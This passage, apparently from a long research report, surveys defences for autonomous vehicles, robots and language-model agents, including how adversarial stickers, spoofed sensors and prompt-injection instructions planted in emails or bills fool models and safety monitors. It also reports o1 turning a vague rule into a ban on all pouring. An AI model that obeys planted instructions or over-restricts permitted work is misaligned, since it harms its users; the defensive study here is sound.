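The physical tests were more limited. With a real lidar on a vehicle, a 3D-printed object escaped detection in 107 of 108 frames. Cao and colleagues tested both sensors together only on a miniature scene, where the object escaped both at 85% to 90% of the positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. There is strong evidence that the two sensors can share a weakness, but the tests did not include a full-size car with both sensors driving towards the object.

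*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes later work, from 2022, in which false lidar signals alone defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, some of which also used a camera. Khan and colleagues explain that this attack kept the false signals consistent with the camera image. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so it may be unable to contradict a false distance from the lidar.

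The same survey lists a 2024 study in which one object misled camera, lidar and radar together. Using three different sensors therefore doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. The object itself is the common cause, and buying sensors from different suppliers doesn't remove it.

### A monitor needs its own evidence

A safety monitor has the same problem if it relies on the readings it is supposed to check. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines robots that use a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action. Some of these robots use the world model as a safety monitor that approves an action only if the predicted outcome is safe.

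In one example from Liu and colleagues, an attacker places a misleading sticker near a glass door, and the robot proposes a path that runs into the door. The monitor is working correctly, but it starts from the same corrupted picture of the room, so it predicts no obstacle for three seconds and approves the path. Liu and colleagues conclude that redundancy must be independent of the safety model, because otherwise the monitor and the system it checks can share an error.

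The Plymouth system is only partly independent in this sense. Its three sensors are physically separate, but all three detection models read the same screen image, and the checks work from the models' detections. Someone who can alter that image can mislead several models without tampering with any sensor, as the perturbation attack did. The checks removed 35% of the loss in that test, but all of it when the attack affected only the camera model. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so the shared image may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a check that read directly from the radar receiver would not depend on the screen image, so an attacker would have to reach the radar too.

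## What do symbolic rules add to the models' predictions?

Symbolic rules let models that do different jobs vote on the same question. An octagon detector can't name a road sign, but the rule "a stop sign is an octagon" turns its output into evidence about whether a sign is a stop sign. Researchers who added such detectors and rules to image classifiers made them much harder to fool when the attack targeted only the main classifier. When they required a guarantee for the whole system, the benefit ranged from very large for pictures of animals to about one percentage point for road signs. The main objection is that the rules rely on facts that also come from models, which an attacker can try to fool too.

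### How a rule enters the vote

The patrol boat's rule about moorings could overrule any vote. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, give each rule a weight instead, so that enough evidence on the other side can outweigh it. For a yes-or-no question such as "Is this a stop sign?", their pipeline combines three kinds of member:

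- The main model answers the question directly.
- A permissive detector looks for something that is enough to make the answer "yes". Its rule has the form "if B, then A", such as "if the sign reads STOP, it is a stop sign".
- A preventative detector looks for something that a "yes" requires. Its rule has the form "if A, then B", such as "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon".

The pipeline scores "yes" and "no" separately. The main model's weight goes to the answer it chose. Each rule's weight goes to every answer that is consistent with the rule, given what its detector found. The probability of "yes" is then

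e^Y / (e^Y + e^N),

where Y and N are the two totals. The full formula also has a term for how common each answer is, which the following example leaves at zero.

Suppose the main model outputs "stop sign", the octagon detector finds no octagon, and the text detector finds no lettering:

| Member | Weight | Added to "stop sign" | Added to "not a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model: "stop sign" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
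| Octagon detector: no octagon | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Text detector: no lettering | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The detectors lower the probability of a stop sign from 82% to about 38%, so the pipeline rejects the main model's answer. The text detector has no effect at any weight, because neither answer breaks the text detector's rule when there is no lettering. If it had read "STOP", its weight would have counted only towards "stop sign", and the probability would have been 62%.

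This is still a weighted vote, but under the rules a permissive detector can only raise the probability and a preventative detector can only lower it. Gürel and colleagues trained the detectors to suit these roles. Permissive detectors rarely give false alarms but may miss some signs, while preventative detectors rarely miss the feature they look for but may report it when it is absent.

The pipeline learns the weights that make the correct answers in its training examples most probable. The main model was almost perfect on unaltered photographs, so it would have received nearly all the weight. To prevent this, Gürel and colleagues flipped its output at random in a chosen share of the training examples. They left the detectors' outputs unchanged, so the learned weights are suited to defending against an attacker who fools the main model but not the detectors.

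### Road signs with stickers and altered pixels

Gürel and colleagues tested the pipeline on twelve of the 43 types of German road sign in a public collection, because writing rules for all 43 would have taken too much work. Each type had one permissive and one preventative rule. An ordinary image-processing program first cut the sign out of its background and kept either the border or the outlines of the symbols inside. The detectors, which were small neural networks, then classified what was left.

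For the physical attack, Gürel and colleagues used stickers that earlier researchers had designed to fool the main model. They added the stickers to the images digitally, which leaves out changes in viewing angle and surroundings. The plain model recognised two of the 40 stop signs with stickers (5%), and the pipeline recognised 35 (87.5%). The difference is far too large to be chance, but with so few images, the pipeline's true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 96%.

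A much larger test used 3,888 images and limited how far the attacker could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the percentage of signs classified correctly, for the plain model and for one that had been through heavy adversarial training:

| Largest change per pixel value | Plain model | Plain model with rules | Adversarially trained model | Adversarially trained model with rules |
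|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 98.28% | 74.74% | 91.46% |
| 4 | 67.31% | 85.39% | 70.24% | 88.58% |
| 8 | 43.13% | 71.76% | 65.61% | 83.23% |
| 16 | 13.50% | 48.89% | 56.22% | 72.02% |
| 32 | 3.63% | 26.13% | 29.04% | 41.90% |

Rules raised the plain model's accuracy under the strongest attack from 3.6% to 26.1%, but the model with rules still misclassified almost three-quarters of the signs. Adversarial training alone did slightly better than rules alone against the two strongest attacks, but the model then misclassified a quarter of unaltered signs. Adding rules to the adversarially trained model recovered most of the accuracy lost on unaltered signs and made it more resistant to attacks.

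The results for stickers were similar. A model trained specifically against small patches recognised 36 of the 40 signs without rules, one more than the plain model did with them. With rules, it recognised all 40. But that specialised model was right on fewer than 1% of signs under the strongest pixel attack. The better argument for rules is that they helped against many kinds of attack without retraining the main model for each. For example, rules raised the plain model's accuracy from 34% to 63% against artificial fog shaped to mislead it.

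The published figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because Gürel and colleagues tried eleven values for the share of flipped training examples and reported the best result for each type of attack. They used 40% for the stickers and 80% for the pixel changes in the table. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so can't choose the share to suit it. The pipeline still beat the main models with the share fixed at 50%, so choosing the best share doesn't explain the whole improvement.

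### What the attackers knew

In the table above, the attacker had full knowledge of the main model but did not try to fool the detectors, and the stickers weren't designed to fool them either. But an altered image still reaches every member, and the detectors held up much better against the stickers than against the strongest pixel changes. The plain model was almost useless in both cases, so most of the difference between 87.5% and 26.1% must come from the detectors.

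Gürel and colleagues couldn't apply the usual full-knowledge attack to the whole pipeline. That attack works by calculating how each pixel affects the output, and some of the pipeline's image-processing steps don't allow the calculation. Instead, they trained an ordinary network to imitate the pipeline's answers, then designed altered images against the imitation. They also did this with an imitation of the main model alone, which allows a direct comparison:

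| Largest change per pixel value | Pipeline's accuracy, imitation of the main model | Pipeline's accuracy, imitation of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91.36% | 89.76% |
| 8 | 79.53% | 76.18% |
| 16 | 61.21% | 56.07% |
| 32 | 41.85% | 37.50% |

Attacks aimed at the whole pipeline therefore reduced its performance by a further two to five percentage points. With two of the adversarially trained models, the pipeline did 0.9 and 1.7 points worse than the main model alone under the strongest of these attacks.

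This is a weak test of the pipeline against an adaptive attacker. The imitation copied the pipeline's answers but not its separate detectors or rules, so the attacker couldn't attack them one by one. Attacks on either imitation also did less damage than the full-knowledge attack on the main model, although the pipeline used different weights in that test. Warren He and colleagues defeated several combined defences that had done well in their designers' own tests. These results don't show whether this pipeline would have withstood similar attacks.

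### What the theorem guarantees

Gürel and colleagues also prove a condition under which the pipeline is more accurate than its main model, averaged over unaltered and attacked inputs. It depends on two rates for each detector:

- The truth rate, α, is how often a permissive detector responds when the sign is present, or a preventative detector finds nothing when the sign is absent.
- The false rate, ε, is how often a permissive detector responds when the sign is absent, or a preventative detector finds nothing when the sign is present.

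With n detectors of each kind, the pipeline is guaranteed to do better if

γ > √(4 ln(1 / (1 − a)) / (n + 1))

for both unaltered and attacked inputs. Here a is the main model's average accuracy over both. To calculate γ, take the main model's accuracy on the inputs in question, subtract one half, add the truth rates of one kind of detector, subtract the false rates of the other kind, and divide by n + 1. There are two ways to assign the kinds, and the lower result counts.

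The guarantee becomes easier to reach with more detectors. In a simplified case, the main model is always right on unaltered inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, both answers are equally common, and all detectors have the same α and ε whether or not the input is attacked. The pipeline's accuracy is then at least

1 − e^(−n(α − ε)²).

If α is 80% and ε is 30%, five detectors of each kind guarantee 71% accuracy, ten guarantee 92%, and twenty guarantee 99%. These figures use n in the exponent. Gürel and colleagues print 2n, which gives a stronger guarantee, because their proof mistakenly treats the outputs of 2n detectors as if there were only n.

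The key assumption is that the members err independently, given the true sign and whether the input was attacked. Eckhardt and Lee's argument about difficulty applies here too. Some attacked images are more heavily altered than others, and a badly damaged image is likely to mislead several detectors at once. If so, adding detectors won't bring the accuracy close to 100%.

The theorem doesn't explain the success with the stickers, because the pipeline didn't meet its condition. If the task is treated as a yes-or-no question about stop signs, the pipeline had one detector of each kind, and the plain model's average accuracy was 52.5%. Even with perfect detectors, γ would be 0.275 on the attacked signs, and the condition requires more than 1.22. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the pipeline could still improve on the main model, as it did in the experiment. That experiment is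 therefore the only evidence for this small set of rules.

### Extending a certificate through the rules

A certificate for a single model is a proven limit on how far its output can move when an attacker changes the input by a given amount. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, extend this to a system with rules. They first calculate how far each detector's probability can move, then how far the final answer can move if every probability shifts within its range.

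For the first step they use randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many copies of the input with random noise added. If σ is the strength of the noise and p the averaged probability, an attack of size C can't push the probability below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A detector that is 90% confident stays above 61% if the attack is as large as σ. If the attack is twice as large, its confidence could fall to 24%.

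The second step depends on how the rules combine probabilities. Yang and colleagues mainly use a Markov logic network, which considers every combination of true and false statements and gives more weight to combinations that satisfy more rules. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a road sign so that a cat detector gives a probability of 90%, while an animal detector correctly gives 10%. The rule is that a cat is an animal, and for simplicity the network allows no exceptions:

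| Combination | Weight before the rule | Weight after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cat but not animal | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |
| Animal but not cat | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |

The probability of a cat is now 0.09 / 0.19, or 47%, so the rule has stopped the attack. But it has also raised the probability of an animal from 10% to 53%, although the animal detector was right. The rule brings the two outputs closer together without showing which is wrong.

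The number of combinations doubles with every extra statement, so 25 statements give about 34 million combinations and 163 give more than 10⁴⁹. Adding up their weights exactly belongs to a class of counting problems with no known method that stays fast as the problem grows. Yang and colleagues prove that checking a certificate is at least as hard in general, because a fast way to check certificates could be used to do the counting quickly.

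The method avoids part of the difficulty by calculating a cautious limit instead of the exact one. The final probability is the total for the combinations that make the answer true, divided by the total for all combinations. To find an upper limit, the method maximises the numerator and minimises the denominator separately, as if the attacker could make two different attacks at once, then tightens the result with adjustment terms. The certificate is therefore safe but may be smaller than necessary. The method still needs exact totals, so it suits small or simply structured sets of rules. For one simple structure, a Bayesian network in the form of a binary tree, the limits are exact.

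### How much the certified systems gained

Yang and colleagues tested this on pictures of 18 kinds of primate, with 25 detectors for the animals and for groups such as "ape" and "monkey". The rules stated which groups contained which animals and which labels excluded each other. They assumed that the attacker could alter the inputs of only some detectors. The figures below show how often the system was certain to stay correct, for noise of strength 0.5:

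| Share of detectors attacked | Attack of size 0.5, with rules | Attack of size 0.5, one model | Attack of size 1.0, with rules | Attack of size 1.0, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.88% | 47.62% | 73.07% | 16.79% |
| 20% | 74.07% | 47.49% | 52.85% | 16.15% |
| 30% | 69.07% | 47.36% | 43.47% | 16.12% |
| 50% | 55.81% | 46.35% | 26.24% | 15.84% |

The advantage of rules shrinks quickly as the attacker reaches more detectors. Yang and colleagues explain that when many outputs are false, the rules can make the system more confident in the wrong answer. The single model's figures hardly change as the share of attacked detectors grows, presumably because that model is always under attack. The table covers attacks on up to half of the detectors. It would be a fair guide if each detector had its own input, but when all of them read the same camera frame, a single altered image reaches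 every detector.

In another test, Yang and colleagues attacked every detector. The system extracted share prices from news articles and checked that yesterday's price, today's price and the reported change agreed. When they lowered each detector's confidence in its first choice by 0.5, the system was certified correct in 100% of cases with rules and 94.74% without them. When they lowered it by 0.9, the figures were 58.82% and 38.39%. This attack weakened the correct answers but did not strengthen any particular false ones. An attacker who forged both prices and a matching percentage change would satisfy both rules.

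The share-price figures are also hard to reconcile. Yang and colleagues report that the detectors were right 91.33% of the time without an attack. A model can't be certified correct more often than it is correct, so this figure and the certified one must measure different things.

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) made the approach practical for larger sets of rules. It replaced the exact calculation with a graph neural network, which passes information between statements that appear in the same rule. Training alternates between fitting this network to the current rule weights and improving the weights. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of rules instead of the number of combinations.

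CARE also obtains its certificate differently. It adds noise to the input thousands of times, runs all the detectors and rules on each copy, and takes the most frequent answer. If the leading answer wins on a share p of the copies and the runner-up on a share q, no attack smaller than

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the result. With σ = 1, a certificate of size 2.0 requires shares of about 97.7% and 2.3%. Because the calculation treats the whole pipeline as one model, the certificate holds even if the attacker knows every detector and rule. It is a statistical guarantee, which Zhang and colleagues set at 99.9% confidence.

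They compared CARE with the best existing methods and with a network that learned the same extra labels, such as an animal's attributes, but used no rules. The table gives the percentage of test cases certified correct:

| Task | Size of attack | Best existing method | Extra labels, no rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal | 2.0 | 36.0% | 34.0% | 61.8% |
| 50 five-letter words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 11.8% | 73.6% |
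| 12 kinds of road sign | 0.4 | 83.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 53.8% | 54.5% |

Compared with the network that had the extra labels but no rules, CARE gained most on the animals and words, where it could use many separate facts. The animal system used 85 attributes, such as stripes or flippers, and 1,590 rules. In the word system, any three letters in their positions were enough to identify one of the 50 words. Road signs offered fewer facts, and the main model probably already had much of the information in their shapes. For PDF files, almost all the improvement came from the extra labels, since a network without rules did nearly as well.

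CARE certified more of the animal pictures when it had more attribute or group detectors. With ten, it certified 29.2% of the pictures at size 2.0, less than the best existing method. With 30 it certified 40.8%, and with 70 it certified 57.8%. Some of the gain may come from the graph network itself, because it also learns from the correct labels and may find useful combinations that aren't in the rules.

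These certificates cover only small changes. The animal pictures have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of size 2.0 spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by about 0.5% of its range. The same size of change could take at most four colour values from 0 to 1. The certificates therefore don't cover stickers or a painted hull.

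### Can the attacker forge the facts too?

The stop-sign calculation fits two different attacks. In one, an attacker has altered a speed-limit sign so that the main model outputs "stop sign", and the octagon detector correctly finds no octagon. In the other, the sign is a stop sign, but an attacker has altered its border so that the octagon detector misses the shape. The main model and the detector give the same outputs in both cases, so the pipeline gives 38% in both. This corrects the main model's mistake in the first case but discards its right answer in the second. A detector with a large weight protects the system only while it is hard to fool, and the large weight makes it a more attractive target.

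Yang and colleagues and the CARE paper reply that an attacker must now fool several models in a way that satisfies the rules. To pass off the speed-limit sign as a stop sign, the attacker also has to mislead the octagon detector, which would bring the probability of a stop sign back up to 82%. The sign example adds only one fact to falsify, but an animal has dozens of recorded attributes, and a false label is hard to maintain if most of them contradict it.

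CARE's tests give this reply some support. In one example, an attack made the main model label a dolphin as a panda and also misled the detectors for spots and paws. The detectors for flippers and swimming still worked, and the pipeline corrected the label to "dolphin". When Zhang and colleagues attacked one of twelve models at a time, few of the others changed their outputs. But these attacks misled other detectors only by accident. An attacker who knows the rules can look for a single image that misleads all the necessary detectors, as Warren He and colleagues did with the digit specialists.

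Forging an octagon may still be harder than fooling another digit classifier. The specialists all had to recognise the same digit, so they could share a weakness, while the octagon detector checks only the border. If it relies on the border's shape, the attacker may have to make a change that people would notice. This argument is therefore strongest for facts about large, visible features, and weakest when each fact comes from another network that relies on the same fine detail. Within its limits, the CARE certificate resolves the question, because it also covers images designed to produce a consistent set of false facts.

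An attacker can also choose a mistake that breaks few rules. Yang and colleagues point out that their rules can't help if the attacker completely fools the detector that separates gorillas from chimpanzees and orangutans, since all three are great apes. The road-sign rules have a similar gap, because signs for speed limits of 20, 50 and 120 have the same border and differ only in their digits. Gao and colleagues score misreading a speed limit as among the most dangerous errors.

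Writing rules therefore means identifying the mistakes that would do the most harm and finding a fact that contradicts each one, such as the radar track in the case of the painted boat.

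## Can a rule check block a bad action when perception has been fooled?

A rule check can block a bad action even when the models are wrong about the scene, but only if the facts the rule relies on are still right. A limit on engine power holds whatever the cameras show, while a rule about keeping away from crewed boats fails if the system mistakes one for a buoy. In recent tests on language-model agents, fixed rules about actions cut successful attacks to zero or close to it, though the agents usually completed fewer legitimate tasks. The rules did well largely because they relied on records the attacker couldn't alter.

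The road-sign and animal rules corrected a model's prediction. Rules about actions restrict what the system may do with a prediction, without changing it.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known design of this kind in a 2001 article. The Simplex design has three parts:

- A complex controller performs well, but nobody can fully verify it.
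- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- A monitor passes on the complex controller's commands as long as the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Otherwise it switches to the simple controller, which is the system's fallback.

Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of the other.

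Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. A small verified component lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts it instead. The user always gets a correct list, usually quickly.

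A command to a boat or an aircraft is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command is carried out. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the limits that the second one can handle.

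Unlike an N-version system, this design doesn't need two controllers that fail independently. Foo's slides, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise Sha's 2001 article as concluding that reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on having a simple, reliable core.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can remove that guarantee. An intruder could cause such a crash on purpose. *S3A* (2012) therefore puts both parts on separate hardware and has the monitor check the computer's behaviour as well as that of the machine it controls.

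Separate hardware doesn't help against forged sensor readings, because both controllers receive the same sensor data in the standard design, as described in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018).

The simple controller is hard to verify if it is a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft with neural network controllers provably avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes output unsafe commands.

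### How early the switch must come

The system has to switch to its fallback, the simple controller, while the fallback can still work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the system safe from then on. A common method is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the system can change and how long it is until the next check.

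Suppose the patrol boat must stay at least 50 metres from a stationary contact. Its fallback is to reverse the engines, which takes two seconds to have any effect and then slows the boat by half a metre per second every second. The monitor checks the distance once a second. If v is the speed and a the rate of slowing, the braking distance is v²/(2a):

| Part of the distance | At 10 metres per second | At 20 metres per second |
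|---|---|---|
| Up to one second until the next check | 10 m | 20 m |
| Two seconds for the engines to respond | 20 m | 40 m |
| Braking | 100 m | 400 m |
| Required clearance | 50 m | 50 m |
| Total | 180 m | 510 m |

At 10 metres per second, which is about 19 knots, the monitor must switch as soon as it detects the contact within 180 metres. If it waited until the boat was 50 metres away, the boat would cover 20 metres before it began to slow and would hit the contact at about 8.4 metres per second.

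The calculation also depends on the measured distance. If an attacker makes the contact appear 100 metres farther away than it is, the monitor switches to the fallback only when the true distance is 80 metres or less. The boat then hits the contact at more than six metres per second, even though the monitor, the fallback and the arithmetic all work correctly. If the radar doesn't detect the contact at all, the monitor never switches.

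Designers can add a larger margin for measurement errors, but the system will then switch more often when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar problem with limits that engineers calculate in advance, which are only as good as the analysis behind them and can become too cautious.

### Removing unsafe choices

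Unlike Simplex, which switches between whole controllers, shielding works on individual actions. It was developed for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a checker, the shield, from a formal specification of what must never happen. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second method also works with a system that has finished learning.

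To build the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the specification with a simplified model of how the world can behave. They treat the combination as a game between the world and the system, in which the system responds to each event. An algorithm finds every state from which the system can avoid failure for ever, whatever events the model allows. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

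Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds and lets in up to two litres a second, so opening it can add six litres before it can close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although 94 litres is itself a safe level. Planning ahead in the same way, a shielded car brakes long before it reaches a cliff.

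Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and forbids an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to one. The first of the proof's two assumptions is that the simplified model includes everything that can happen in the real world. If three litres a second could flow into the tank, the limit of 93 would be too high. The shield has to work only in worlds that match the model, so the construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a success for the shield.

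The other assumption is that the shield receives the true state of the world. If the tank holds 97 litres but the gauge shows 90, the shield allows the valve to open and the level can rise to 103. The experiments didn't test shields with false inputs. In one of them, a learner played a submarine game from the screen image alone, but the shield read its inputs directly from the game's simulator. The shielded systems broke no rules and often learned faster, which is good evidence that shields work when their information is reliable.

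### DARPA's assurance programme

Through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, funds work on combining learned models with explicit reasoning. SpaceWar's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists the universities and companies involved and describes three planned phases, starting in gaming environments and ending with a live exercise in which an autonomous system carries out a reconnaissance mission. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was to test what the other teams built.

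One of those teams, led by the research institute SRI, proposed a system called TrinityAI that keeps a predictive model of its surroundings and compares new sensor data with its predictions. SRI wants it to withstand manipulation by an adversary. A sudden false reading would presumably conflict with the predictions, but predictions based on an already corrupted picture of the surroundings can repeat the error, as the robot's safety monitor did at the glass door.

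Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* gives the programme's budget as $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. It attributes the drop in 2026 to a reorganisation and, probably, the programme nearing its end. These accounts describe aims and spending but report no test results, so experiments on software agents are better evidence of what explicit checks achieve.

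### Checks on what an agent may do

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software such as "send this payment" or "delete this file". In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a bill, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. A policy check examines each tool call before it runs, and it doesn't have to read the email that may have fooled the model.

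AgentSpec is a language for writing such checks. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition, and a response, such as stopping or asking the user. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested it on a household robot that received both hazardous and harmless instructions. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the kind of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none, but it completed 54.26% of the harmless tasks instead of 58.62%.

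These were dangerous requests, not attacks designed to get round the rules. Some of the rules also depend on perception. One allows the robot to pour water only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet. If a camera model mistook a laptop for a houseplant, this rule would presumably allow the robot to pour.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested rules against prompt injection in the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used test that combines ordinary requests with planted instructions. NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules before the agent starts work, then applies the rules without a model. One rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. The check takes these facts from the user's messages and tool results, never from what the agent claims.

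The attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs without the rules and in none with them. They succeeded in 5.6% of runs against Progent, a competing system in which a language model writes a policy for each request. Most of those successes came from requests that don't name the recipient, such as paying a bill "like last month", so the policy couldn't restrict where the money went. Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed NOMOS, but they ran both systems with the same model and tasks.

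Another approach controls where information can travel. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. One writes a plan from the user's request and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Ordinary software runs the plan, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each tool call. A hidden instruction in an email can therefore change a value, such as a name or an address, but can't add a step to the plan.

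*SPA* (2026) also tracks the source of each value. In its results, attacks succeeded only four times without the source checks, yet adding the checks cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by almost half.

| System and test | Attacks or hazardous tasks that succeeded, without and with the check | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 79%, then 0% | 58.62%, then 54.26% |
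| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | 46.5%, then 0% | 79.2%, then 70.8% |
| Progent, AgentDojo banking | 46.5%, then 5.6% | 79.2%, then 62.5% |
| SPA, all AgentDojo tasks | 4 of 949 runs, then 0 | 53.0%, then 29.0% |
| CaMeL, main published result | Zero for some models | 84%, then 77% |

The CaMeL figures come from Yu and colleagues' summary, which also gives losses of 3 to 32 percentage points for different models. The NOMOS loss of 8.3 points is based on only 16 tasks, and the true change could be anything from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 2. The systems used different models and tasks, so only NOMOS and Progent are directly comparable.

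The losses share a cause, which is that the checks block legitimate actions when these rely on data an attacker could have planted. In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. NOMOS refuses the payment because an attacker would plant a false number in the same place. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks with no attacks, CaMeL and their own extension of it both blocked 17 of them.

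The simplest checks take very little time. NOMOS returns a decision within microseconds, and AgentSpec tests a rule's condition in about one to three milliseconds, on tasks that took the agents between 10 and 25 seconds. A checker that uses a language model is slower. Yu and colleagues rebuilt one that reads the whole conversation before each important action, and it lengthened the average run by 74%.

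A model-based checker also gives up the guarantee. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a checker that extracts rules from policy documents and uses a language model to help check an agent's actions against them. It gives the rules learned weights, because treating every rule as absolute can cause many false alarms. It found 90.1% of the rule violations, with false alarms in 4.8% of cases, so it is a useful detector but still misses some violations.

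### The check is only as good as its policy

Ordinary attack tests can overstate how well a rule check works, because the model may ignore the planted instruction on its own. *Sapien* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which assumes that the attacker already controls the agent and then searches for any sequence of permitted tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) comes close to testing whether a rule check can block a bad action when perception has been fooled, because it inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work. The attack still succeeded in 18 of 609 pairs of task and attack. In four of those 18, the policy lacked a rule against a particular combination of actions.

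A fixed policy can also withstand an adaptive attacker. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), attacks became more successful against an undefended agent as the attacker made more attempts, but none succeeded against an agent with a policy fixed in advance. When a language model chose the policy, attacks succeeded in around 10% of the banking scenarios. The attacker may have influenced that choice, or the model may have chosen badly on its own.

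Even with a fixed policy, the attacker can still steer the agent towards anything the policy allows. In eight of the 288 NOMOS runs, the agent made a payment that the attacker had planted, but to somebody the customer had paid before. The attacker received nothing, but the customer hadn't asked for the payment. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) states that a sound check of this kind misses no violations of the policy it enforces, but this guarantee doesn't cover harm that the policy permits.

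Policies are also hard to write. When a language model turned an airline's rules into code for NOMOS, only 10 of the 79 proposed rules were usable. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before taking any action, so it blocked the two tools needed to identify them. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

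CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily express rules about the order of calls. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any of it runs. For example, it can require somebody to approve disconnecting a computer before the agent disconnects it. The extension caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote to test such rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

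### Which limits hold when perception fails

A tool call is easier to check than a scene at sea. The name of the tool and the amount of a payment are part of the command, so the check can read them exactly. A boat's speed command is just as easy to read, but most rules about navigation also need a fact about the outside world. The patrol boat's rules would depend on perception to different degrees:

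| Rule | Fact that the check needs | How an attacker could defeat it without touching the check |
|---|---|---|
| Never exceed half power | The command itself | No false reading can |
| Stay inside the permitted area | The boat's own position | Spoof the position receiver |
| Stay 200 metres from every contact | Distance to each contact | Hide the contact from the radar or falsify its distance |
| Stay 200 metres from crewed boats and 30 metres from buoys | Distance and the correct label | Paint the hull to look like a buoy |

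The first rule holds whatever the models output. The second, a geographic limit, holds even if every camera model is wrong, but it needs a chart and a position that can both be trusted. A satellite receiver alone doesn't provide a trustworthy position, so the boat could check the receiver against instruments that measure its own turns and acceleration. These instruments need no outside signal, but their position estimate drifts over time.

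The last two rules are meant to prevent the same accident. If the rule doesn't depend on the label, the painted hull no longer matters, but the boat has to make a wide detour around every buoy. It couldn't pass through a channel less than 400 metres wide with a buoy in the middle.

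## When models and rules disagree, which answer should stand?

When models and rules disagree, a system should usually guard against the mistake that would do the most harm, even if that means overruling most of its models. A vote counts the support for each answer but doesn't account for the harm each mistake would do. Designers can include that harm by scoring how bad each outcome would be or by ranking the system's priorities. Both methods make the system more cautious, which an attacker can exploit with false alarms. Passing the decision to a person helps only if that person has enough time and information.

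### One conflict, six ways to settle it

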